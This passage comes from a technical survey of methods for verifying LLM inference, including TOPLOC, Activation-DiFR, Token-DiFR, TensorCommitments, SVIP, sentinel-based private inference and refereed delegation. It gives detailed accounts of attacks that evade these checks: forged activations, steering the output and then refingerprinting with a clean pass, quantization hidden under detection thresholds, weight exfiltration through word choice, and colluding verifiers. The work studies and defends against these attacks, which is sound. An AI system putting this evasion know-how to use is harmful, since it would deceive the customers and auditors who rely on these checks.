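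A server that forges its activations is harder to catch, and the evidence on this comes from specific attacks. In one, the researchers used gradient descent, the method used in training, to adjust the input to Llama-2-7B to make the model produce a chosen output. Across about 3.5 million paths, the smallest difference between the forged and honest activations was 0.373. In another, they swapped the scores of the most and least likely next tokens, then adjusted the activations entering the first block to fit. The smallest difference in that attack was 0.031.

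These distances compare forged activations with honest ones, which the customer doesn't have. The customer tests only whether each opened value follows from the values below it, and a forgery can be far from the honest activations and still pass that test almost everywhere. In the swap attack, for example, the forger runs the real model from the first block onwards, so nearly every later value follows correctly from the one before, and the break is near the bottom of the path.

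A looser tolerance also lets more forgeries pass. On a toy three-layer network, the researchers forged activations by working backwards from a false output, inverting the weight matrices. None of the forgeries passed at every layer with a tolerance of 0.0001, but about 12% did with 0.01 and 73% with 0.1.

Anchuri and colleagues point out that a forger can change a single neuron in a layer of N neurons and compute everything above it correctly. A random path exposes the change only if it passes through that neuron, which happens with probability 1/N. Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096 entries, so one path would catch such a change about 0.02% of the time, and the customer would need around 12,000 paths to catch it 95% of the time. The researchers therefore leave security against arbitrary forgery of language model outputs as an open problem, except where two servers do the same work and at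 least one is honest.

### Committing with polynomials

Baser and colleagues also commit to activations and open a few, but they replace the hashes with polynomials. For example, the polynomial f(x) = x² + x + 3 represents the activations 3, 5 and 9 because it takes those values at positions 0, 1 and 2. To commit, the worker evaluates f at a secret point τ. It doesn't know τ, but public parameters made in advance contain the powers of τ in a form that hides τ and still allows the calculation.

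To open position 1, the worker claims that f(1) = 5. If so, f(x) − 5 must be divisible by x − 1, and it is, since x² + x − 2 = (x − 1)(x + 2). The worker sends the quotient, x + 2, evaluated at τ in the same hidden form, and the verifier checks that f(τ) − 5 = (τ − 1)(τ + 2). An elliptic-curve operation called a pairing lets the verifier check this product without seeing the numbers. If the worker had claimed that f(1) = 6, it would have needed to divide x² + x − 3 by x − 1, which leaves a remainder. No polynomial quotient exists in that case, and a worker who doesn't know τ can't forge a value that passes the check.

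TensorCommitments, their scheme, extends this to a tensor, an array with several axes such as layer, token and position in the vector. The polynomial has one variable per axis. An opening at the point (ω₁, …, ωₘ) with the claimed value y has one quotient qᵢ per axis:

f(X₁, …, Xₘ) − y = Σᵢ qᵢ · (Xᵢ − ωᵢ)

The extra axes save time. Fitting a polynomial through 4,096 values took the researchers 4.1 seconds with the values in one long list and 0.125 seconds with them in a 64-by-64 grid.

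A Terkle tree combines many such commitments under one root. It resembles a Merkle tree, except that each parent holds a polynomial commitment to its children, arranged as a grid, instead of a hash of them. Baser and colleagues compare the two with 64 children per node. Terkle openings are far shorter in that setting, because each Merkle opening has to include 63 neighbouring hashes at every level. The comparison puts Merkle trees at a disadvantage, since they usually have two children per node. With two children, an opening among 16.8 million blocks needs only 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. A more distinctive advantage of polynomial commitments is that a verifier can add them together, and so check that one committed tensor is the sum of two others without seeing any of them.

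The drawback is a trusted setup, in which somebody has to choose τ, publish the parameters and destroy τ. Anyone who kept τ could open a commitment to any value. Several parties can run the setup jointly to reduce this risk.

### Choosing which layers to audit

A Terkle root, like a Merkle root, only commits the worker to its activations. After receiving the root, the verifier picks entries from some of the layers, and the worker opens each one along with the inputs that produced it. The verifier recomputes each entry from those inputs and the model's weights, and accepts the opened value if the two differ by no more than the tolerance.

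Noise in some layers changes the output much more than noise in others. Baser and colleagues estimate each layer's influence from the eigenvalues of its weight matrices and concentrate the verifier's checks on the most influential layers. In simulations of 1,000 attacks on each model, this method covered up to 75% more of the attacked layers than other ways of choosing which layers to check.

With a fixed choice, however, an attacker also knows which layers are safe to alter. The researchers therefore let the verifier sometimes pick layers at random instead, and tested both policies against an attacker who knew them. With the fixed choice, every alteration outside the audited layers escaped, although only 4% of them changed the output. With random choice, 20% of alterations escaped, and about 11% of all attempts both escaped and changed the output. The fixed choice did better on average in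 this test because the attacker altered the unaudited layers without looking for changes that would affect the output. If an attacker searched for such a change and found one, the fixed policy would miss it. Random choice gives every layer some chance of an audit, if the budget is large enough to cover any single layer.

The chance of accepting a wrong computation depends on how widely the error spreads. If the verifier audits a given layer with probability p, a fraction ρ of that layer's entries is wrong by more than the tolerance, and the verifier samples k entries, then

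Pr[accept] ≤ 1 − p · [1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. With p = 0.1, k = 50 and 5% of the entries wrong, the verifier catches the error at least 9% of the time. If only one entry in 4,096 is wrong, this falls to about 0.12%. Narrow changes are as much of a problem here as they are for random paths.

### Overhead and attack tests

Baser and colleagues measured the overhead on LLaMA2-13B with an A100 GPU, where processing 512 tokens took 10.165 seconds. The worker spent another 98.6 milliseconds committing and proving, or 0.97% of the inference time. Verification took about 12 milliseconds, or 0.12%, and needed no GPU. The worker sends 880 bytes per inference, plus the data for the audited entries. On three newer models of 9 to 14 billion parameters, the worker's overhead was between 0.39% and 0.93%.

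They tested the scheme against three kinds of tampering:

- In the attacks on weights, they added random noise scaled to each layer's own variation.
- In the attacks on activations, they added similar noise directly to the numbers passing between layers.
- In the attacks on prompts, they swapped words or names to change the meaning of the answer, then overwrote part of the final activations with values from a clean run.

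These attacks were designed to leave the largest values in the last layer almost unchanged, because TOPLOC, the strongest earlier scheme, checks those values. TensorCommitments detected 96% of attacks overall, against 83% for TOPLOC, and its largest gain, 48%, was on altered prompts. The choice of attacks favours TensorCommitments, since they target TOPLOC's known weakness. On TOPLOC's own attacks, such as a hidden instruction to praise tacos, the two performed about equally.

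If the worker runs the approved model correctly on an altered prompt, every entry still follows correctly from its inputs, so layer audits alone won't detect the change. The verifier also has to check the first committed activations against the prompt it sent.

In a further test, the researchers targeted their own rule for selecting layers, using three ways that a provider might cut its costs:

| What the provider did | TensorCommitments detected | TOPLOC detected |
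|---|---|---|
| Replaced weight matrices with cheaper approximations | 92% | 73% |
| Skipped layers | 99% | 97% |
| Computed in 4-bit integers and reported 16-bit floating point | 90% | 62% |

Baser and colleagues write, "Binding alone does not establish provenance." A worker can run a different model and commit to its activations without any inconsistency. Only the audits can expose this, and they miss errors that are within the tolerance or in entries the verifier didn't sample.

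In a pipeline, commitments can also help locate a fault. Worker 2 commits to the activations it sends, and worker 3 commits to the ones it receives. These should be the same stored numbers, so rounding can't make the commitments differ. If they do differ, the fault lies at that hand-off. If they match but an audit of worker 2's layers fails, the fault is worker 2's.

### Catching a repeat cheater

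Random checks that rarely catch any one wrong answer can still catch a provider who cheats all the time. Let q be the probability that the verifier catches a given wrong answer. The cheater survives one answer with probability 1 − q. If the checks are independent, the cheater survives n wrong answers with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the probability of being caught at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 1% and n = 300, 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching the cheater. A provider who cheats on only one request in ten faces the same chance of being caught after serving 3,000 requests.

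The formula assumes that the provider can't recognise the requests that the verifier will check. In the scheme in *IMMACULATE* (2026), the server sends each answer with a commitment to the scores behind each choice of token. The customer can ask for an audit afterwards, so the server has to treat every request as one that somebody may check. It stores about one kilobyte per token and can delete this data after a set period if nobody asks for an audit.

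How the verifier distributes its checks also affects q. If it checks every entry of one answer in 100, q is 1% no matter how few entries are wrong. If it checks a few entries of every answer, q is high for a substituted model, whose activations are wrong almost everywhere, but tiny for a single altered neuron.

Penalties can deter cheating even when q is low. Suppose cheating saves the provider an amount g per answer and being caught costs P. Cheating loses money on average if qP is greater than (1 − q)g. With q = 1%, P must be more than 99 times g, which is easy to arrange when cheating saves a fraction of a cent per answer. This only works if the provider has something to lose, such as a deposit or a reputation, and can't return under another name.

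The threat of a penalty doesn't deter an intruder on the provider's server, because the provider pays the penalty. It also fails when one wrong answer is worth more to the attacker than any penalty, or when the customer acts on the answer before the audit and can't undo the result. If the verifier catches each wrong answer with probability q = 1%, an average of 99 go out before it catches one. An auditor checking whether the provider has substituted a cheaper model may accept that, but a hospital relying on a single diagnosis needs q to be close to 1 for that answer, so the verifier has to check nearly all of the computation.

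## Re-running the model and comparing activation fingerprints

The most direct way to check nearly all of a computation is to repeat it. In a replay, the verifier runs its own copy of the model on the same tokens as the worker and uses the resulting activations as a reference. In the five-worker example, the verifier appends the 200-token answer to the 1,000-token prompt and runs them through the model in a single prefill pass to get the activations at every position.

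That pass is faster than generating the answer, because the chip has to read the key-value cache from memory again for every new token during decoding and spends much of its time waiting for data. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times, and Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, put it at three to ten.

The verifier needs the model's weights and enough GPU memory to run them. A verifier with both could have generated the answer itself, so replay mainly suits checking a small random sample of a large volume of answers. A provider could test its own servers this way, and an auditor could do the same for an open-weight model. Customers of a closed model can't replay anything because they don't have the weights. Rinberg and colleagues propose that providers run the check on a separate server with its own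 hardware and software, so that an intruder who takes over the machines generating the answers does not also control the check. That server can run slower, more tightly secured software because it doesn't have to keep up with live traffic.

### TOPLOC: comparing the largest values

To compare activations, the verifier also needs some record of the worker's. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, calculate that the final-layer activations for 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each would fill 6.7 terabytes with a 70-billion-parameter model. Because a hash can't tolerate rounding, they use a fingerprint instead, a short summary that changes only a little when the activations change a little. Their scheme, TOPLOC, works as follows:

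1. Every 32 tokens, the worker takes the activation that leaves the last layer and finds its 128 largest values, ignoring signs, and their positions in the vector.
2. The worker fits a polynomial through these 128 points, with the position as x and the value as y, and sends the polynomial's coefficients.
3. The verifier replays the text and finds the 128 largest values in its own activation for the same token.
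4. The verifier evaluates the worker's polynomial at the positions it has found and compares the results with its own values.

Suppose only the two largest values counted, and the worker found 4 at position 1 and 10 at position 3. The line P(x) = 3x + 1 passes through both points, so the worker sends 3 and 1. If the verifier finds the same values at the same positions, they match P(1) = 4 and P(3) = 10. If the worker ran a different model, the verifier's largest values might be at positions 2 and 4. The line gives 7 and 13 there, which are unrelated to the verifier's own values.

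With the polynomial, the worker doesn't need to send the positions. A fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations of 32 tokens in an 8-billion-parameter model. The worker fits the polynomial in integer arithmetic, so this step adds no rounding error.

TOPLOC uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. A value near zero often results from two large numbers almost cancelling, which leaves mostly their rounding errors. Ong and colleagues compared the values from generation and replay at the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers. The exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, but for only 91.5% of all 4,096 values.

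The verifier accepts a bfloat16 fingerprint if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and if, where the exponents match, the mantissas differ by a mean of at most 10 and a median of at most 8. Ong and colleagues chose these limits after looking at the errors in their honest runs, which covered two types of GPU, tensor parallelism and three attention kernels. The worst honest run had 28 mismatched exponents.

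Tampered runs had many more mismatched exponents than honest ones. When the worker used a different model, at least 125 of the 128 exponents differed. When somebody had added a hidden instruction to the prompt, such as one to advertise a vitamin supplement, at least 67 differed. TOPLOC also caught workers who computed in 16-bit precision when the specification called for 32-bit. It made no errors in any of these tests. With a 13-billion-parameter model, the worker took an extra 0.26 milliseconds per token, and each validation took 81 milliseconds.

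All of these were large changes. Ong and colleagues warned that 8-bit floating-point weights were hard to distinguish from bfloat16, and that a verifier might be able to do so only with the same hardware and attention kernel as the worker. They did not test compressed key-value caches. Karvonen and colleagues later reported that TOPLOC's single threshold, intended for all models, fails to detect small deviations such as quantization. This fits Baser and colleagues' tests, in which TOPLOC did poorly on quantization.

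### Activation-DiFR: random projections

Karvonen and colleagues published an alternative fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, in November 2025 and presented it at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026. It uses the whole activation instead of its largest values. The worker and the verifier derive the same random matrix P from a shared seed. P has one column for each of the D entries in an activation and only k rows, where k is far smaller than D, and the rows are perpendicular to one another and of length 1. If a is the worker's activation and â is the verifier's, then

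f = Pa, f̂ = Pâ, d = ‖f − f̂‖

Each number in f measures how far the activation extends in one randomly chosen direction. The worker sends these k numbers, and the verifier treats a large d as a sign that the two computations differed.

A few random directions are enough because of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that projecting a set of points onto enough random directions and rescaling the result nearly preserves the distances between the points. The number of directions needed depends on the number of points and the desired accuracy, but not on the original number of dimensions.

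For example, take activations with four entries and a P with the rows (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). The worker's activation (3, 1, 2, 4) gives f = (5, 0), and the verifier's activation (3, 1, 2, 2) gives f̂ = (4, 1). The fingerprints are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Keeping two dimensions out of four typically scales distances by √(2/4), and dividing 1.41 by that factor gives 2, the true distance between the activations.

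The match is exact here only because of the numbers in the example. An activation of (4, 1, 1, 4) also gives (5, 0), so the fingerprint misses that change. Random rounding errors rarely produce such a change, but someone who knows P and can alter activations before the worker fingerprints them could choose one deliberately. If k is 32 and D is 4,096, a change can lie in any of 4,064 independent directions without affecting the fingerprint. The verifier can prevent this by revealing the seed only after the worker has committed to its activations, but then the worker has to store them.

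Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens per answer, in nine configurations. The reference configuration ran bfloat16 weights in vLLM on an H200 GPU. The honest alternatives used a different GPU, tensor parallelism or another inference program. The four faulty configurations used 4-bit weights, an 8-bit key-value cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong random seed.

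They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a faulty batch of tokens looks more suspicious than an honest one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They also computed a stricter AUC that considers only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches. The table gives both for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, strict AUC | 8-bit cache, AUC | 8-bit cache, strict AUC |
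|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 | 0.921 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.700 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Two tokens are therefore enough to raise the ordinary AUC for detecting 4-bit weights above 0.999. A verifier who must rarely accuse an honest worker would want four tokens for 4-bit weights and about 16 for the compressed cache.

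A classifier trained on TOPLOC's values for each model also detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens, so TOPLOC's trouble detecting quantization came largely from its fixed threshold. Activation-DiFR's advantage is that it needs less data. In the hardest case, an 8-bit cache with the worker on an A100 and the verifier on an H200, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, and TOPLOC needed 32. When both sides used H200s, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.56.

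Activation-DiFR failed to detect a wrong seed or a wrong temperature. With 16 tokens, its strict AUC was about 0.51 for both, barely better than guessing. These faults affect which token the sampler picks, but the activations for the resulting text were correct.

### Consistent text and genuine generation

An attacker can exploit the same blind spot. A fingerprint shows that the model produces a given set of activations when it reads a given text, but not that the model generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of "*reconstructability* rather than *generation authenticity*".

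Suppose a provider controls all five workers and wants a patient with chest pain to read that they should stay at home.

1. While generating the answer, the provider adds a fixed vector to the activations after layer 40, which steers the model towards the advice it wants.
2. Once the answer is complete, the provider removes the alteration and runs the prompt and the answer through the unaltered model in one prefill pass.
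3. It computes fingerprints from this second pass and sends them to the verifier.
4. The verifier replays the same text through the same model, gets the same activations apart from rounding, and accepts.

A narrower tolerance wouldn't catch the attack, because the fingerprints are correct for the text. Even the bit-exact replay that Cankaya describes would accept them if the attacker reproduced the claimed run's arithmetic. The attack requires one extra prefill pass.

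Faking the fingerprints requires control of the machine that computes them. If only worker 3 is dishonest and worker 5 fingerprints the activations as it generates the answer, the fingerprints will reflect worker 3's alteration, and the replay will expose any effect larger than the tolerance. The same applies to changes caused by a memory fault or a network intermediary. Fingerprints are therefore much stronger evidence against accidents and partial break-ins than against a provider who is dishonest throughout.

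Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could save money by letting a small model write the answer, then running the large model over it once to compute the fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider would still have to run the correct model, and so would still bear the costs it wanted to avoid. The provider would still need the memory for the large model, but their own throughput figure suggests that it would save chip time. If prefill is three to five times as fast as decoding, reading the answer with the large model takes 20–33% as much chip time as writing it. If the small model uses a tenth as much chip time as the large one, the provider spends 30–43% of the chip time that an honest provider would spend on the answer's tokens.

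### Token-DiFR: checking the choice of each token

Closing this gap requires checking the sampling as well as the activations. Random sampling can be checked if the customer chooses the random seed, because each sampled token is then almost fixed. The provider must not choose the seed, because it could try different seeds until the honest model produced the answer it wanted.

Token-DiFR, the companion method to Activation-DiFR, applies this to the way vLLM samples. For each candidate token i, the program takes the model's score ℓᵢ and adds a random number gᵢ, which it derives from the seed and multiplies by the temperature T:

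zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

The candidate with the highest total becomes the next token. A verifier with the same seed computes the same gᵢ, so its totals differ from the provider's only if the scores differ. For each token, the verifier subtracts its total for the token the provider reported from its own highest total. This margin is zero when the reported token is also the verifier's top choice.

Suppose the candidates are "hospital", with a score of 5.0, and "home", with a score of 3.0. The temperature is 1, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.2 and 0.9. Adding these to the scores gives totals of 5.2 and 3.9, so an honest provider would choose "hospital". If a provider steered the model to "home", the margin at that token would be 1.3. Rounding changes a choice only when two totals are almost equal, so it usually leaves a margin close to zero.

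Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens match exactly between an honest provider and the verifier, and that where they differ, there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The match rate was 97% when Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on an A100 and the verifier used an H200. Token-DiFR needs no fingerprints because it uses the output tokens as evidence.

It needs more tokens than Activation-DiFR because faulty models also pick the right token most of the time. With 4-bit weights, about 93% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens still matched. Detecting the 4-bit weights took about 300 tokens for an AUC above 0.999, and 1,000 for a strict AUC that rounded to 1. Detecting the compressed cache took 10,000. The smallest faults can still go undetected when the honest pool mixes different GPUs, as noted in the earlier discussion of tolerance.

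The shared seed also makes the check hard to cheat. Cross-entropy, a simpler test, measures how unlikely the provider's tokens are on average according to the verifier's copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues beat this test by lowering the temperature of the quantized models until their average matched the honest average. Cross-entropy then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the quantization.

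Rinberg and colleagues measured how much data a dishonest server could still hide under this kind of check. Their attacker controls an inference server and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in its choice of words, so any choice the verifier tolerates can carry stolen data. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the capacity for hidden data to under 0.5% of the traffic, with a false alarm rate below 1%. At 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

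That result concerns bulk theft, but one wrong word can ruin a medical answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Token-DiFR judges batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens as a whole, and a 200-token answer is a small part of such a batch. To check single answers, a verifier can instead look for individual tokens with large margins. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, only about one token in 100,000 had a margin above 4.3, so a very unlikely token forced by the attacker stands out.

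About four honest tokens in 10,000 fall outside the verifier's list of permitted candidates because rounding moved them across the cut-off, so one such token in an answer does not prove tampering. When two candidates are nearly tied, as "Queens, New York" and "New York City" were in the Feynman example, an attacker can pick the second without leaving a noticeable margin.

Token-DiFR also depends on knowing the provider's exact sampling procedure. Karvonen and colleagues did not test it with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model proposes several tokens at a time and the large one accepts or replaces them. To check such output, the verifier would also need the small model and a record of which tokens the large model accepted.

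### An audit of five providers

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) uses no random numbers, so the verifier doesn't need a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used greedy decoding to audit five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company 2,000 prompts, collected about 500,000 tokens, and compared the average margins with those from their own copies of the model at different precisions.

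Groq's score fell between those of the bfloat16 reference and the copy with an 8-bit cache, which is consistent with the near-bfloat16 service it advertised. SiliconFlow advertised 8-bit weights, and its score was close to theirs. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged further. The researchers found a likely reason for Cerebras and DeepInfra, which both used an older chat template with an older system prompt. Their hardware may have computed everything correctly on an input that differed from the verifier's.

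A dishonest provider could pass this audit by running the full model only for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for all others. Checking ordinary traffic requires sampling seeds, so providers would have to let customers set them.

### A secret test for a customer without a GPU

The hospital workstation from earlier can't run the model, so it can't use any of these replay methods. It needs a test that takes little compute to check and that the worker can't pass without running the right model. Part of the test has to stay hidden from the worker, because otherwise the worker could work out the expected result and send it without running the model.

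*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses two small neural networks for this, which a trusted platform trains once for each large model. The provider runs the large model on the prompt, feeds the last layer's activations to the first small network, and sends the customer the output, about 4 kilobytes. The customer feeds that output to the second network, which should produce a particular label. In the simplest version, the label records which words appear in the prompt, so the customer can work it out without the large model. The platform trains the two networks only on activations from the specified model, and they produce wrong labels when given another model's activations.

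In this simple version, the provider can work out the label too. It can then search, without running any language model, for a 4-kilobyte output that leads to that label. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time. SVIP therefore makes the label depend on a 48-bit secret as well as the prompt. The platform gives the secret to the customer and gives the provider only a scrambled form of it, which goes into the first network along with the activations. This lets the provider do its part of the computation without being able to predict the label.

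Sun and colleagues tested SVIP with five specified models of 13 to 70 billion parameters and six substitutes of up to about 7 billion. SVIP wrongly flagged honest providers on 3.0–4.4% of prompts and accepted a substitute on at most 2.4%. They calculate that if both rates are under 5%, combining the results of 30 prompts reduces each kind of error to below one in 100,000. The check takes the provider and the customer less than 0.01 seconds each per prompt, and the customer's networks need about 1.4 gigabytes of memory.

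A secret becomes less secure with use, because a provider who collects enough prompts under it can train an adapter that converts a small model's activations into convincing imitations. For Llama-2-13B, this attack succeeded less than 50% of the time with up to 400 prompts. A provider can also pose as many customers, collect pairs of secrets and their scrambled forms, and try to learn to unscramble them, but this attack succeeded at most 40% of the time even with 200,000 pairs. Sun and colleagues recommend changing the secret every 400 to 600 prompts and retraining the networks after 200,000 secrets, which allows 80 to 120 million prompts between retrainings.

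These tests covered substitution with much smaller models, a far cruder kind of cheating than quantization. The label also depends only on the prompt, so a provider could run the right model once over the prompt, return a valid result, and let a cheaper model write the answer. Like the fingerprints, SVIP can therefore show consistency with the right model without showing that this model generated the answer. Ong and colleagues also object that SVIP relies on a trusted third party to retrain the networks.

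### Verification from private inference

Private inference is another way to hide a test. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) observe in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that a provider who can't read the prompt can't tell a test question from a real one. In fully homomorphic encryption, the provider computes on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In secure multi-party computation, several servers each hold a share of the data that is meaningless on its own, and they compute the result together.

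In their first protocol, the customer hides a few sentinel tokens, usually three, at random positions in the prompt. The customer sets the attention rules so that the sentinels and the real tokens don't attend to each other, which keeps the answer unchanged. The provider returns scores for every position. The customer then compares the sentinels' scores with the correct ones in a public table, which a trusted party has computed in advance with the specified model.

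To see whether the scores identify a model, Pal and colleagues ran 50,000 three-token sequences through each of several Llama and Qwen models and added up the absolute differences between sets of scores. Repeating an honest computation with different batch sizes gave a difference of at most 10.9. The smallest difference from a wrong model was 471, for a model given one more training step on a single document, and 8-bit weights gave at least 3,499. Pal and colleagues suggest a threshold between 15 and 20. The honest runs varied only the batch size, so a verifier whose providers use different kinds of GPU would first have to measure the noise from the hardware.

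The check detects tampering only at the sentinel positions. If a 100-token prompt includes three sentinels, a provider who skips one token at random has a 97% chance of missing all three. Skipping one token saves almost nothing, so this gap hardly matters when the provider wants to cut costs. It matters more when the provider wants to corrupt the answer, because corrupting one random position also has a 97% chance of going undetected. Altering every position in the same way would disturb the sentinels and fail the check.

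The second protocol therefore marks the real tokens too. The customer picks one of 100 noise patterns and mixes it into every token's vector before encryption. A small trained network then predicts the pattern from each token's final activation. A provider who skipped a token has at most a one in 100 chance of matching the pattern for that token. On Llama 3.2 1B, the network identified the correct pattern about 99% of the time, and the noise did not make the model worse at predicting text.

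That accuracy is too low for long prompts. The customer accepts only if every guess is right, so if the errors are independent, an honest provider has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of passing the check on a 100-token prompt. The customer could allow a few wrong guesses, but a dishonest provider could then skip or corrupt about as many tokens. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol has neither perfect completeness nor perfect soundness.

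Both protocols can avoid the gap between consistency and generation by letting the customer pick each token from the scores it receives, but this requires a round trip for every token. If the provider samples the tokens instead, the customer can check the choices afterwards when the temperature is zero. For higher temperatures, Pal and colleagues suggest a separate cryptographic proof of each choice.

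Hiding the prompt and the sentinels from the servers makes this method slow. Pal and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on a 128-token prompt with SIGMA, a two-server system for multi-party computation, using an A100 GPU. Each new token took about 22 seconds, and a 100-token answer took about 38 minutes. This is roughly 15 times as fast as zkLLM's cryptographic proofs on the same hardware, but the guarantees are weaker. If the two servers collude, they can read the prompt and find the sentinels.

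More recent work tries to reduce this overhead by having the server do less in private. *Maverick* (2026) describes a protocol for open-weight models in which a weak device, such as a phone, sends only the linear operations, mainly matrix multiplications, to an untrusted server. The device hides its inputs with pseudorandom masks and checks the returned products. This adds negligible work for the server.

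## Several workers computing the same step, and finding the wrong one

Replay needs a verifier with enough GPUs to run the model. A customer without them can pay several workers to compute the same step, then compare their results.

### Duplication and voting

Suppose the customer sends worker 3's input to a second machine that holds the same layers. If the two outputs agree within the tolerance for rounding, the customer accepts them. If they disagree, at least one machine is wrong, but the customer can't tell which. The customer can then send the input to a third machine, accept the output that two machines agree on, and suspect the machine that disagrees.

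Running a step on two machines doubles the compute, and running it on three triples it, which *TAO* considers impractical for large models. Duplicating only a random sample of requests uses less compute but leaves most answers unchecked.

The vote also depends on most of the group being honest. If two of the three machines belong to one dishonest operator, they outvote the honest machine and make it look like the culprit. Drawing the group at random from a large pool reduces this risk only slowly. If the attacker controls a fifth of the pool, the chance of holding at least two of three places is

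3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

With five machines the chance of a dishonest majority is 5.8%, and with seven it is 3.3%.

Honest machines can also agree on a wrong result. A compiler bug, like the one that disrupted token selection at Anthropic in 2025, is present on every server that runs the compiled program, so three such servers can return the same wrong number and pass the vote unanimously. If only two of the three have the bug, they outvote the correct one. Mixing different chips and software makes shared faults less likely, but the machines then round differently, so the customer has to allow a wider tolerance when comparing their results.

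### Narrowing a dispute to one layer

Refereed delegation needs only two workers, provided at least one is honest. A third party, the referee, resolves any disagreement using far less computing power than either worker. Anchuri and colleagues trace the method to work by Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum. Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism use it to settle disputes over computations done outside the main chain.

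Suppose two workers have each run all 80 layers of a model on the same prompt, and their final activations differ. There must be a first layer where their activations differ, and the referee finds it by bisection, halving the range of possible layers at each step. It starts by asking both workers for a hash of their activations after layer 40. If the hashes match, the disagreement starts after layer 40. Otherwise, it starts at layer 40 or earlier. The table shows the steps for a dispute that starts at layer 54.

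| Round | Layer compared | Hashes | Layers still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | match | 41–80 |
| 2 | 60 | differ | 41–60 |
| 3 | 50 | match | 51–60 |
| 4 | 55 | differ | 51–55 |
| 5 | 52 | match | 53–55 |
| 6 | 53 | match | 54–55 |
| 7 | 54 | differ | 54 |

Both workers have now reported the same activations after layer 53 but different ones after layer 54. The referee recomputes only layer 54 from the activations after layer 53, which is one eightieth of a forward pass, and rejects the worker whose result doesn't match. Seven rounds are always enough for 80 layers, because halving the range seven times can narrow up to 128 layers down to one. A model twice as deep needs only one more round.

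Lying about the intermediate hashes doesn't help a cheating worker. The honest worker computes every layer correctly, so wherever the search ends, only the honest worker's output follows from the agreed input.

If neither worker is honest, the method can fail in two ways. The workers can collude and return the same false answer, in which case nobody calls the referee. The method can also accept a wrong answer when they cheat separately. If one falsifies layer 20 and the other falsifies layer 60, the search ends at layer 20, the referee rejects the first worker, and the second worker's false answer is accepted.

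Because of rounding, two honest workers with different GPUs may already have different hashes after layer 1. The search would then stop there, and the referee would reject an honest worker. Verde, which applies refereed delegation to machine learning, avoids this with a library of operations that add numbers in the same order on every chip. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Verde recomputes only the operations on which the workers diverge, such as a single attention head.

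### TAO: disputes with a tolerance

*TAO* instead lets the workers use their ordinary fast kernels and sets tolerances separately for each operation. It treats a model as a graph of operators, which are single operations such as a matrix multiplication. The models in its tests have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators. Every operator gets two tolerances, one from theory and one from measurement.

The theoretical tolerance follows from how floating-point arithmetic rounds. In the 32-bit format, one addition is off by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴ of its result. If a kernel adds up the numbers xᵢ using k additions, the computed sum ŝ and the true sum s satisfy

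|ŝ − s| ≤ γₖ · Σᵢ |xᵢ|, with γₖ = ku / (1 − ku)

This bound holds even if every rounding error has the same sign. If the errors are independent and average to zero, they partly cancel, and γₖ can be replaced by about 4u√k with at least 99.93% confidence. For 4,096 additions of numbers whose absolute values sum to 1,000, the worst-case bound is about 0.24 and the probabilistic bound is about 0.015. The bounds for other operators combine the errors of their individual steps.

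The measured tolerance comes from running 50 inputs per model on up to four types of GPU and comparing each operator's outputs between every pair of GPU types. The largest difference seen at each percentile is multiplied by three as a safety margin. A worker therefore has to match the whole distribution of honest errors, so it can't give every number the largest error allowed for any single number. In the language models tested, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

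A dispute then runs as follows:

1. The model's owner publishes commitments to the weights, the graph and the measured thresholds.
2. A worker runs the model, commits to the input and output, and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a fixed period, the worker gets paid.
3. Anyone with the model can rerun the request. A challenger whose result differs by more than the thresholds allow opens a dispute.
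4. The worker divides the graph into consecutive parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger recomputes the parts and picks the first one whose output exceeds its thresholds. The two repeat this within that part until a single operator remains.
5. Both sides now agree on that operator's inputs. The worker loses if its output lies outside the theoretical bound. Otherwise a committee recomputes the operator and votes on whether the output lies within the measured thresholds.

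Disputes took 11 to 13 rounds with two parts per round, and about three rounds with 12 or more parts. The challenger's extra computation was 0.39 to 1.24 forward passes. The committee still needs an honest majority, but its members recompute one operator instead of the whole model.

### Attacks within the tolerance

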